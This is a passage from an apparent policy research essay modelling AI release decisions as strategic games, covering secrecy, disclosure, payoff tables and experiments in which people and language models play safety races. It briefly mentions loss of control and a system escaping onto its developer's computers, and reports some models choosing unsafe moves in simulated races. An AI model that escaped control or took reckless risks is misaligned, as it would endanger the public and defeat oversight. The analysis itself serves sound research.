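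Long secret periods may become more common. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear view on what companies will do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only 20 percent expected public release. One participant thought a company would sell cheaper models trained on the outputs of a stronger one that it never released. Even frequent public releases would then reveal little about the company's internal models. Other participants cited pressures against secrecy, including leaks, boasting and the need to earn money.

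### Knowing how close a rival is

Learning how capable a rival is can affect a state differently from learning that the rival has stopped. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues by letting luck affect who wins. As in that model, public knowledge of capabilities can make closely matched rivals cut corners, but it can also persuade a state that is far behind to stop.

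Publishing capabilities makes the race safer overall unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. In one example, publication becomes the more dangerous option at about the point where a state tied with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent by giving up a tenth of its safety. If the gain is smaller, luck matters enough that cutting corners brings too little benefit.

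Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can go wrong. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4, but it still built more than 1,000 by 1965. The example is imperfect, because the build-up continued after the United States learned it was ahead.

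Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine whether states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it takes the risk of cutting corners on safety, and catching up would lower the shared risk. In their model, making a technology safer can also tempt states to deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided, which offsets some or all of the benefit.

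### What to reveal and what to share

Pacing depends on a quick response, so an agreement should promptly warn each developer when another exceeds the agreed speed. The warning does not have to reveal how capable either developer is. This matters because Tan expects full monitoring to calm a race while a rival is clearly years from deployment, but to cause a sprint near the end, when a laggard sees that the leader is almost ready. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether each developer is within the limit, so that developers know when to respond without learning exactly how close the race is.

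Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators who work inside companies, such as staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, to reveal internal progress before deployment. In the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how fast they were progressing. METR designed the pilot to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents, not to alert competitors. It published the report on 19 May, so a rival that relied on it would have learned about a sprint in February or March at least seven weeks late.

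*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and oversight of their internally deployed models. Developers could publish some of this information and put some in the confidential reports that new rules in California, New York and the European Union require. A confidential report can help a regulator enforce a speed limit, but it does much less for an agreement that relies on rivals responding to each other, unless the regulator quickly tells them about a violation.

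Monitoring does little about the reward for being first. Tan therefore proposes sharing the prize, for example through a *windfall clause*, a commitment by the winner to redistribute some of its gains. The share s should be large enough that neither state deploys until the expected benefit to both together exceeds the cost and the expected harm to both. This requires

s = (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D].

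In the earlier example, the follower would have to receive 44 percent of the prize if D is 20 and 49 percent if D is 100. At 50 percent, leading is never worthwhile, because the leader gets the same share of the prize as the follower and also bears the cost of deployment. Tan also considers making the leader post a deposit that it would lose if it deployed an unsafe system. To have the same effect, the deposit would have to be 2D, or eight times the value of the prize when D is 20, and Tan concedes that nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe.

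Companies can divide revenue much more easily than states can divide military dominance, and a winner with lasting control could keep everything. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a bargain that relies less on the winner's promise to share. While the race is still undecided, the leader shares other technical discoveries in return for the laggard's agreement not to pursue the dangerous technology. Each side can stop cooperating if the other does, so the agreement can sometimes last without outside enforcement.

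## What decides which game is being played

People who favour different games mostly disagree about facts, such as how much danger a second release adds or how badly an actor suffers if left behind. A simple unpublished model, which uses invented numbers for illustration, produces deadlock, a prisoner's dilemma, chicken, a stag hunt or harmony, depending on those facts.

### One model, five games

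Two actors each choose whether to release or hold. Each release causes a disaster with probability p, independently of the other. If there is a disaster, each actor loses D, whether one release or both caused it. If there is no disaster, an actor that releases alone gains W and the one that holds loses l. If both release safely, each has an even chance of gaining W or losing l, so each expects (W − l)/2. If both hold, each gets 0.

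| Payoff | Formula |
|---|---|
| T (releases alone) | (1 − p)W − pD |
| R (both hold) | 0 |
| P (both release) | (1 − p)²(W − l)/2 − [1 − (1 − p)²]D |
| S (holds alone) | −(1 − p)l − pD |

Releasing alone beats joint restraint if T is above 0, which means

pD < (1 − p)W.

Answering a release with a release pays if P is above S. Joining in raises the chance of disaster by p(1 − p), because the second release makes a difference only if the first has not already caused a disaster. Subtracting S from P and dividing by 1 − p gives the second test:

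pD < (1 − p)(W − l)/2 + l.

An actor that fails both tests always holds. If it passes only the first, the game is chicken, and if it passes only the second, the game is a stag hunt. An actor that passes both always releases, and the game is deadlock if P is above 0 or a prisoner's dilemma if P is below 0.

The table uses p = 0.1 and W = 10. The last column shows what happens if a second release adds no danger.

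| l | D | T | R | P | S | Game | Game if a second release adds no danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1.7 | −1.9 | Deadlock | Deadlock |
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 0 | −4.0 | −4.9 | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock (barely) |
| 1 | 70 | 2 | 0 | −9.7 | −7.9 | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 100 | −1 | 0 | −15.4 | −10.9 | Harmony | Stag hunt |
| 12 | 100 | −1 | 0 | −19.8 | −20.8 | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

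As D rises, the actors eventually fail both tests, and l determines which one they fail first. If l is below about 8.2, they fail the second test first, and the game becomes chicken before it becomes harmony. If l is higher, they fail the first test first, and the game becomes a stag hunt before it becomes harmony.

This explains a mistake in *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), the Yale essay that sorted AI coordination into four games. In the essay, the harms from two solo projects add up, and a state that stays in the common regime loses nothing when the other succeeds alone, so l is in effect zero. The essay presents one set of numbers as a stag hunt, but the game is harmony because each state does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Against a defector, for example, the first state gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. A stag hunt needs either a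 real loss from being left behind or a second release that adds little danger.

### Does a second release add danger?

Suppose the chance of disaster is p whether one actor releases or both do. Then P exceeds S by (1 − p)(W + l)/2, which is always positive, so the best response to a release is to release too. This rules out both chicken and harmony. D drops out of the comparison, as it does in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

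The dangers from the two releases may also overlap only partly. With D at 70, the game stays chicken only if the second release adds at least 74 percent of the danger it would add if the two risks were independent. Below that, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Published models make different assumptions about whether each additional actor adds to the danger, often without much argument. Abraham and colleagues count the shared harm once, whereas the Yale essay adds the harms together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a follower adds danger only after it overtakes the leader.

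The most direct evidence comes from measuring *marginal risk*, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies pose. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI also ran its biology tests on other open models. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level, so OpenAI thought the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

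This kind of comparison helps with the second test but not the first. It takes earlier releases as given, so it can justify following somebody else's release without showing that anyone should have gone first. The baseline also rises with each riskier release. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 5 percent over the one before raise it by 63 percent in total, and Bengio and colleagues warn about such accumulation. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't compare models with such baselines systematically. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

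For cyber capabilities, which game is being played can depend on the skill and on who released first. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai reported in August 2026 that its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so for everyone else a public GLM-5.3 would be closer to a first release than a second. But Mythos 5 was much better at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 78.0 percent on another test against 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. A public release of Mythos 5 would therefore still add danger after GLM-5.3. It would also be useful to run both models on the same software and count how many flaws only one of them finds.

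When the risk is loss of control, a second, separately built system adds another chance for something to go wrong, unless it shares the first system's fault or the first system stops it. If safety tests found the same failures in models from different developers, that would suggest the risks overlap. It is much harder to test in advance whether a first superintelligence could stop a second.

### The cost of being left behind

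As in the LessWrong model, the loss l matters only to an actor that thinks its rival may release, because l appears only in the second test. Raising l from 1 to any value above about 4.5 turns the game in the chicken row of the table into a prisoner's dilemma, and raising it above 10 turns the game in the harmony row into a stag hunt.

Similarly, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, how much a state gains by winning depends on what the loser gets. If two states are equally capable and there is little uncertainty, joint restraint becomes possible once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and each state pauses whatever the other does once a catastrophe is 8.9 times as bad. Those thresholds assume that the loser of a safe race gets nothing. They fall to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser gets 30 percent of the winner's payoff.

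How fast followers catch up is good evidence about l. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research that puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company that holds back a cyber capability for half a year may lose some customers and win them back later. A state may lose more, because it can't undo a rival's theft of its secrets during those months.

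A developer probably loses little revenue by withholding detailed help with pathogens, since few customers would pay for it. It loses more if the only effective filter also blocks ordinary medical research. The developer could check this by counting how many legitimate requests the filter refuses.

There is no past superintelligence race to measure. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that decision-makers' belief in a decisive prize can drive a race even if the prize isn't real. It also gives reasons a winner might not stay ahead, including model theft and the spread of open weights. Evidence that leads are short-lived would lower both W and l.

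### Who bears the harm

D includes only the harm a disaster would do to the two actors. *Why AGI is not like climate change* adds humanity as a third party. Humanity ranks joint restraint first, even though each actor would rather be the only one to release. The actors' preferences differ even more from humanity's in deadlock, where neither actor wants an agreement, however much outsiders would lose.

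The game also depends on whether a disaster hurts both actors or only the one that caused it. With D at 30, l at 1 and the rest of the model unchanged, both actors release in either case, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm is shared and deadlock if it is not. Shared harm gives the actors a reason to want an agreement, because each suffers from the other's release. It barely changes their best responses, because a rival's disaster hurts an actor whether or not that actor has released too.

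*To regulate or not* (2019), which models companies racing for AI supremacy, found something similar. Its main results hold whether a setback hits one company or all of them. What is best for each company conflicts with what is best for society only under certain conditions, so not every race is a dilemma. In some long races, society would even gain from more risk-taking.

Whether harm falls only on the actor that releases or on everyone matters much more if a second release adds no danger. Once a rival has released, the risk of a shared disaster then gives an actor no reason to hold back, but a private cost, such as paying damages for its own model, still does.

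Records of who paid after earlier incidents, along with the price and limits of insurance, would help estimate how much of the harm a developer would bear. Cyberattacks mostly hurt the people who run the attacked software, so the developer may bear only a small share unless courts make it pay. An epidemic could reach the developer's staff and country, though little of the damage would appear in its accounts. Loss of control is the clearest case of shared harm if it threatens everyone, but if a system escapes and damages only its developer's computers, the loss is mostly private.

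### How many must hold

With more than two actors, the game depends on how harm grows with each release. If five actors each add an independent 10 percent risk, the fifth release raises the chance of disaster from 34 to 41 percent, so the last actor to hold back still prevents about two thirds as much risk as the first release would add. If a single release does all the damage, the fifth adds nothing, and an actor's restraint matters only if every other actor also holds back.

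To know how many actors must hold back, a government would need to count those that have the capability or soon will. For finding software flaws, the number is probably more than one. Besides Z.ai, the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 said in June 2026 that it had reached Mythos-level capabilities by combining AI models with security data and automated tools, according to The Standard. Anthropic's restraint alone therefore cannot keep this capability scarce for long.

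But defenders can patch software, so safety may survive a few releases. This depends on how quickly defenders install patches compared with how quickly attackers exploit the flaws, and both speeds can be measured. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive functions of GLM-5.3 to verified users. If such limits still worked after people downloaded and altered the model, a release would be only a partial defection, but critics doubted that the limits would hold.

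Biological defences are slower, so one set of weights that really helped someone make a dangerous pathogen could be enough to cause serious harm. To prevent this, everyone able to publish such weights would have to hold back. Loss of control may also take only one system, but fewer actors would have to hold back if building that system requires a huge amount of computing power. That number could grow as training becomes cheaper.

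### Whether the actors see each other's moves

Suppose that A chooses first, B sees the choice, and A cannot reverse it. The effect is different in each game:

| Game in the table | What happens if B sees A's move |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both still release |
| Chicken | A releases and gets 2; B holds and gets −7.9 |
| Stag hunt | A holds, B holds too, and both get 0 |

In a stag hunt, actors who can see each other's choices can coordinate on withholding the capability, though each has to keep checking because the other could still release it later. In chicken, the same visibility rewards whoever releases first. In a prisoner's dilemma, it helps only if the actors choose repeatedly and detect a release soon enough to respond.

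The relevant measurement is how long it takes rivals to learn of a capability after a developer first uses it. A state could use a private cyber capability for months without its victims knowing that AI was involved. A company could run a model with dangerous biological knowledge internally, and outsiders would have little to observe unless someone misused it.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* contrasts AI development with nuclear tests, which leave seismic and atmospheric traces. It calls computing power one of the few inputs to AGI that outsiders can monitor. A large training run is therefore easier to detect than a decision to let the finished system do research unsupervised, and that decision is the riskier step if the main danger is loss of control.

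### Two actors in different games

The two actors may be playing different games. In the table below, W is 10, l is 1 and D is 70, and only the actor's estimate of p changes.

| Estimate of p | Game as this actor sees it |
|---|---|
| Below 3.1% | Deadlock |
| 3.1% to 7.4% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7.4% to 12.5% | Chicken |
| Above 12.5% | Harmony |

Expert opinion covers much of this range. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent, but uses 15 percent for the wider risk of catastrophe from racing. It cites a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of such a disaster. These figures are for AI in general. Estimates for a single release would be lower, but could easily differ from one another by as large a factor.

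Suppose A puts p at 10 percent and B puts it at 2 percent. By A's estimate, the game is chicken, with the payoffs in the table of five games. By B's estimate, B gets 8.4 by releasing alone, 1.5 if both release, 0 if both hold and −2.4 by holding alone. B is therefore in deadlock and releases whatever A does. If A knows this, it holds, because it expects −7.9 from holding and −9.7 from releasing too, so the only equilibrium is that B releases alone.

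Because A holds back, B gets the outcome it likes best. If a second release added no danger, A would instead expect −2.95 from releasing too, so it would also release. In either case, one optimistic actor is enough to cause a release, but whether a race follows depends on how the risks of the two releases combine.

A company and a government may agree on p but not on D, because the government counts harm to its citizens. A state that is behind may have more to gain by racing than the leader does. When actors differ in these ways, a single label such as "prisoner's dilemma" is wrong for at least one of them, and a measure that would reassure one may have no effect on another.

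Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, so their model cannot produce these mixed cases, but they conclude that cooperation requires a shared assessment of the danger. *Why AGI is not like climate change* similarly predicts that a prisoner's dilemma will shift towards a stag hunt if racers come to believe they would lose control. In the model here, that is true if being left behind is very harmful. With l at 12 and D at 70, the game becomes a stag hunt when both actors put p between 12.5 and 15.9 percent. With l at 1, the game becomes chicken instead as p rises.

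Estimates of the risk are probably easiest to reconcile for cyber capabilities, because attacks are common enough to count. For biological capabilities, researchers can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but they cannot start an epidemic to measure the harm. Estimates are likely to differ most for loss of control, because even a long record without a disaster would be weak evidence about a much more capable system. Asymmetric games are therefore most likely where the possible harm is greatest.

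An actor can also be wrong about its rival's preferences. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes between uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, poor observation of what it does, and uncertainty about what it believes. Inspections mainly help with observation. They may do little for an actor that sees its rival holding back today but thinks the rival is waiting for a better moment to release.

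The nuclear arms race may have involved such a mistake. *The Nuclear Arms Race* (Plous, 1993) argues that American and Soviet preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War but later fitted what Plous calls a perceptual dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best but thinks the other would rather arm alone. Suppose two AI developers are playing the stag hunt from the table of five games, where l is 12 and D is 100, but each thinks D is only 40 for the other. Each then expects the other to release regardless, so both release and get −19.8, although each would have preferred that both hold.

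Since behaviour alone would not reveal the mistake, an outside observer would have to ask about the players' preferences. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, did this for the arms race, using survey data from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and a review of public declarations. A similar survey could ask AI executives and officials to rank the four outcomes and to guess how their rivals would rank them. Confidential answers would be more useful than speeches, which may be bluffs.

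## What experiments show about behaviour in these games

Experiments can show whether people who face a given set of payoffs behave as the model predicts. They cannot show which game AI developers are playing, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Many remedies depend on the model's predictions about behaviour. For example, a penalty deters release only if actors respond to its size, and a promise not to release helps only if others show restraint in return.

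### A race between two companies

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe work moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe work by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

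Choosing Unsafe also increased a player's risk of a setback. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race but did not affect the other player's earnings.

The payoffs for a single round form a deadlock, but the race as a whole can be a different game. The table shows the expected points for players who make the same move in every round, calculated from the experiment's payoff formulas.

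| Maximum risk | T (Unsafe against Safe) | R (both Safe) | P (both Unsafe) | S (Safe against Unsafe) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

In the 60 percent group, a player choosing between these two plans should play Safe only if at least 68 percent sure that the rival will too. In the 90 percent group, 3 percent confidence is enough. But real players could switch between moves, so they still had some incentive to play Unsafe. Against a rival that always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the race, and even in the 90 percent group it carries only a 10 percent risk. Making that one move is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe.

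Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and they expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. In the main analysis of 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups.

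The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the 60 percent group is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the regressions, which control for nationality and other characteristics. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the makeup of the groups may explain part of the difference.

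The researchers' predictions failed, so they ran exploratory analyses. In these, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. This resembles the tit-for-tat play common in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

The experiment gives weaker support to the idea in the paper's title, that laggards take the most risks, than to the idea that unsafe conduct spreads between rivals. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an Unsafe move. This is only just significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis ignores each player's first move (p = 0.11). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Earlier choices affect both a player's position and the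 next move, so these associations may not be causal.

Because the risk was private, the experiment cannot show how people behave when their own gamble endangers others. Shared risk could make them more careful, if they dislike harming others, or less careful, because they would bear only part of the harm.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven language models and the human participants played the same two-player race.

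| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but it did not play like a person. An algorithm grouped the opening rounds of all the players into eleven patterns. Human players appeared in every pattern, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two and about half of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none.

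The language models also responded differently to risk. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the race, in which successful strategies spread through a population. With strong selection, it predicts almost constant Unsafe play at maximum risks of 10 and 60 percent, and almost none at 90. People did not show this sharp change, but Claude Opus 5 did, going from nearly always Unsafe at 10 percent to nearly always Safe at 90. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 12 to 15 percent of the time at every risk level. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next move for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, but it had almost no predictive value for GPT-5-nano.

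A sentence in the prompt could affect the models' play more than any of this. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, Unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to play.

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two small OpenAI models.

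| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although Gan's model of racing labs might suggest it would. But there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe play jumped from 54 percent in the two-player race when a rival was added, but the extra rival may not have caused the jump, since the payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed.

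It is also unclear whether models understand the race. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent. Larger models may well do better, but a sensible-looking move is not evidence that a model has compared the payoffs.

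### Reaching a threshold together

Experiments on climate cooperation offer better evidence about threshold games. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the basic design, which comes from a 2008 study by Milinski and co-authors. Groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 per round into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing it, depending on the group.

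A player who pays an equal share of the target gives up €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps on average €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent, and €36 when it is 10 percent. Reaching the target is therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90 percent, where only about half of the groups reached it. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, people paid more when the risk was high, but most groups missed the target by a small margin. A narrow miss is the worst way to fail, because the players have paid and still face the loss.

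In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost a larger sum. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge.

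Each of the four treatments had ten groups. Where the table gives a range, a spinning wheel determined the actual value after the students had bought their chips.

| Chips needed | Loss per person | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

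Uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm it. When the threshold was known, 98 percent of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with only about a fifth when it was uncertain. Each of the two failures with a known threshold happened because one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

These groups did much better than Milinski's when the threshold was known. Communication and the lower price probably both helped. An equal share of the 150 chips cost €6 and prevented a loss of €15, whereas Milinski's players had to give up half their money to protect the other half. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better outcomes when players could express their mood and expectations, although this did not sway committed free riders.

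### Why an unknown threshold does more damage than an unknown loss

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and each of the ten students plans to buy 15, so every student is pivotal. A student who buys one fewer €1 chip saves €0.95, since the student would have got €0.05 back from it. But the group then falls one chip short, and the student loses €15. If the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the student would still lose €15 on average, so the decision is the same.

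If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group buys enough chips to be somewhere in that range, buying one chip fewer raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. That costs the student €0.15 on average and saves €0.95. The uncertainty turns the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, because each chip is worth €2 to the whole group but only €0.20 to the student who pays €1 for it.

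More generally, if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of w chips, leaving one out costs a student 15/w euros. Full cooperation is an equilibrium only if this cost is at least €0.95, so the range can be no wider than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, with ten groups for each of five ranges.

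| Chips needed | Expected loss from leaving out one chip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 groups avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 groups were certain to avoid it; the rest had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | No group avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | No group avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | No group avoided it |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and seem to come from the same groups, so they are not a replication. The rows between them are new and show cooperation collapsing about where the theory predicts.

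For AI, the threshold might be the number of unguarded releases that defenders can cope with. If developers already agree that a disaster would be terrible, a more precise estimate of the damage may do little to increase cooperation. Learning how much misuse defenders can absorb could help far more, but only if it narrows the range of possible thresholds enough. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 30 did not help any group avoid disaster. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

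An important limit of the comparison is that developers may disagree about the average loss. Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the loss was but kept its average at €15, and all the students knew the odds. A developer that expects a loss of €0.50 when others expect €15 would withhold the chip even if everybody knew the exact threshold.

### Stag hunts and chicken

With a known threshold, the chip game is close to a ten-player stag hunt. Everyone buying nothing is an equilibrium, and so is everyone buying 15 chips, which all players prefer. Eighteen of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, which is encouraging for people who see the release decision as a stag hunt, at least if the developers can talk to each other and the danger threshold is clear.

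In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play a stricter stag hunt. The payoff for hunting a hare was always 12, while the payoff for hunting the stag was 20 if all ten took part and zero otherwise. If the others decide independently, an agent should hunt the stag only if it thinks each of them is at least 94 percent likely to do so. The copies coordinated on the stag almost regardless of what they could see of each other's past moves. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice, an advantage that ten separate companies would not have.

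In some of the other games, letting agents see more of each other's moves lowered payoffs. In a threshold public-goods game, the group's total payoff was 3,628 when no agent could observe another's moves and 2,793 when all could. Ilami and Heydari think the agents copied each other's low contributions. Payoffs also tended to fall as visibility increased in a game about a bar that is pleasant only when uncrowded. That game resembles chicken, since each agent wants to go if enough of the others stay away. These results come from one small model, but they are a reason to test a transparency rule before assuming it will encourage restraint.

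Cobben and colleagues compared a wider range of models using their GT-HarmBench scenarios, which present the games as stories about dangerous uses of AI. Each of the fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, played against itself. The table shows how often they chose the actions that gave the two players the highest total payoff.

| Game | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
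| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |

The models did best in chicken, even though mutual restraint is an equilibrium in the stag hunt but not in chicken. Cobben and colleagues think the catastrophic outcome in the chicken stories deterred the models. Payoffs alone do not explain the choices, because five of the fifteen models cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. When given only the payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, without a story, the models chose the selfish equilibrium move 91 percent of the time.

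Six of the models also played with added mechanisms, such as messages, contracts and a mediator who privately recommended a move to each side. The mediator helped most, raising the share of best choices across all games by 31 percentage points. But in chicken, the rate of crashes, in which neither side yields, rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. This happened because models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve, which is the best response to a swerve but leads to a crash if both sides have been told the same thing.

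### Testing for errors of judgement

Players in all of these experiments are told the payoffs, or at least the odds, so the experiments cannot test the unilateralist's curse, which arises from mistaken estimates of those payoffs. Holt and Sherman's bidding experiment supports one step in the argument, the winner's curse, but its buyers were trying to make a profit rather than help a group.

A direct test would give several people separate, imperfect estimates of how much an action would help or hurt the whole group, let any one of them take the action, and vary the size of the group. If nobody adjusts for the others, harmful actions should become more common as the group grows, at the rate predicted by Bostrom and colleagues' formula. A smaller rise would suggest that people hold back of their own accord. Another version could let participants vote or compare estimates first, to measure how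 much this reduces harmful actions.

### From a £2 prize to a frontier laboratory

The people in these experiments had little to lose. The race's prize was worth £2, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave every student a separate €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. A company deciding whether to release a model may have billions of dollars at stake, and a state may fear for its survival. It isn't clear whether higher stakes would make players more or less cautious, because both the prize and the disaster would matter more.

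The decision-makers differ too. Players in the race had two minutes for each move and did not know their rival. A company can spend weeks on a release, with lawyers and safety staff involved, and its executives may have known their competitors for years. These differences should reduce careless mistakes, but companies also face pressures that the players did not, such as investors who want revenue or employees who threaten to leave. Governments differ even more from the players, since they must also consider voters, allies and military secrets.

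For these reasons, the percentages should not be applied to AI developers. There is no evidence that companies will choose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time, or that nine in ten agreements with a clear threshold will succeed. The effect of an uncertain threshold is more likely to hold for companies, because theory predicted it in advance, it was very large, and the reasoning about pivotal choices applies to a company as much as to a student. Companies might even respond more strongly. Students facing a wide range still bought around 80 chips per group when self-interest alone would have led them to buy none, and a more self-interested firm might buy fewer. It is plausible that unsafe moves provoke unsafe replies among companies too, but this needs a preregistered test, preferably one with shared risk.

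Language models are poor substitutes for people in this research because their play is narrow and easily changed by a prompt. They are more useful as evidence about AI agents that might one day advise on such decisions or make them. For that purpose, researchers would need to test the particular model with the instructions it will receive, against different models as well as copies of itself. In GT-HarmBench, scores were 6 percentage points lower on average when different models played each other, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

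## What developers' release decisions show

Real developers' decisions have the high stakes that the experiments lack, but outsiders have to infer the payoffs. A developer that holds while its rivals hold probably prefers R to T. One that still holds after a rival has released probably prefers S to P. So the most useful details of each case are what the developer gave up and what its rivals did next.

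### GPT-2 and its copies

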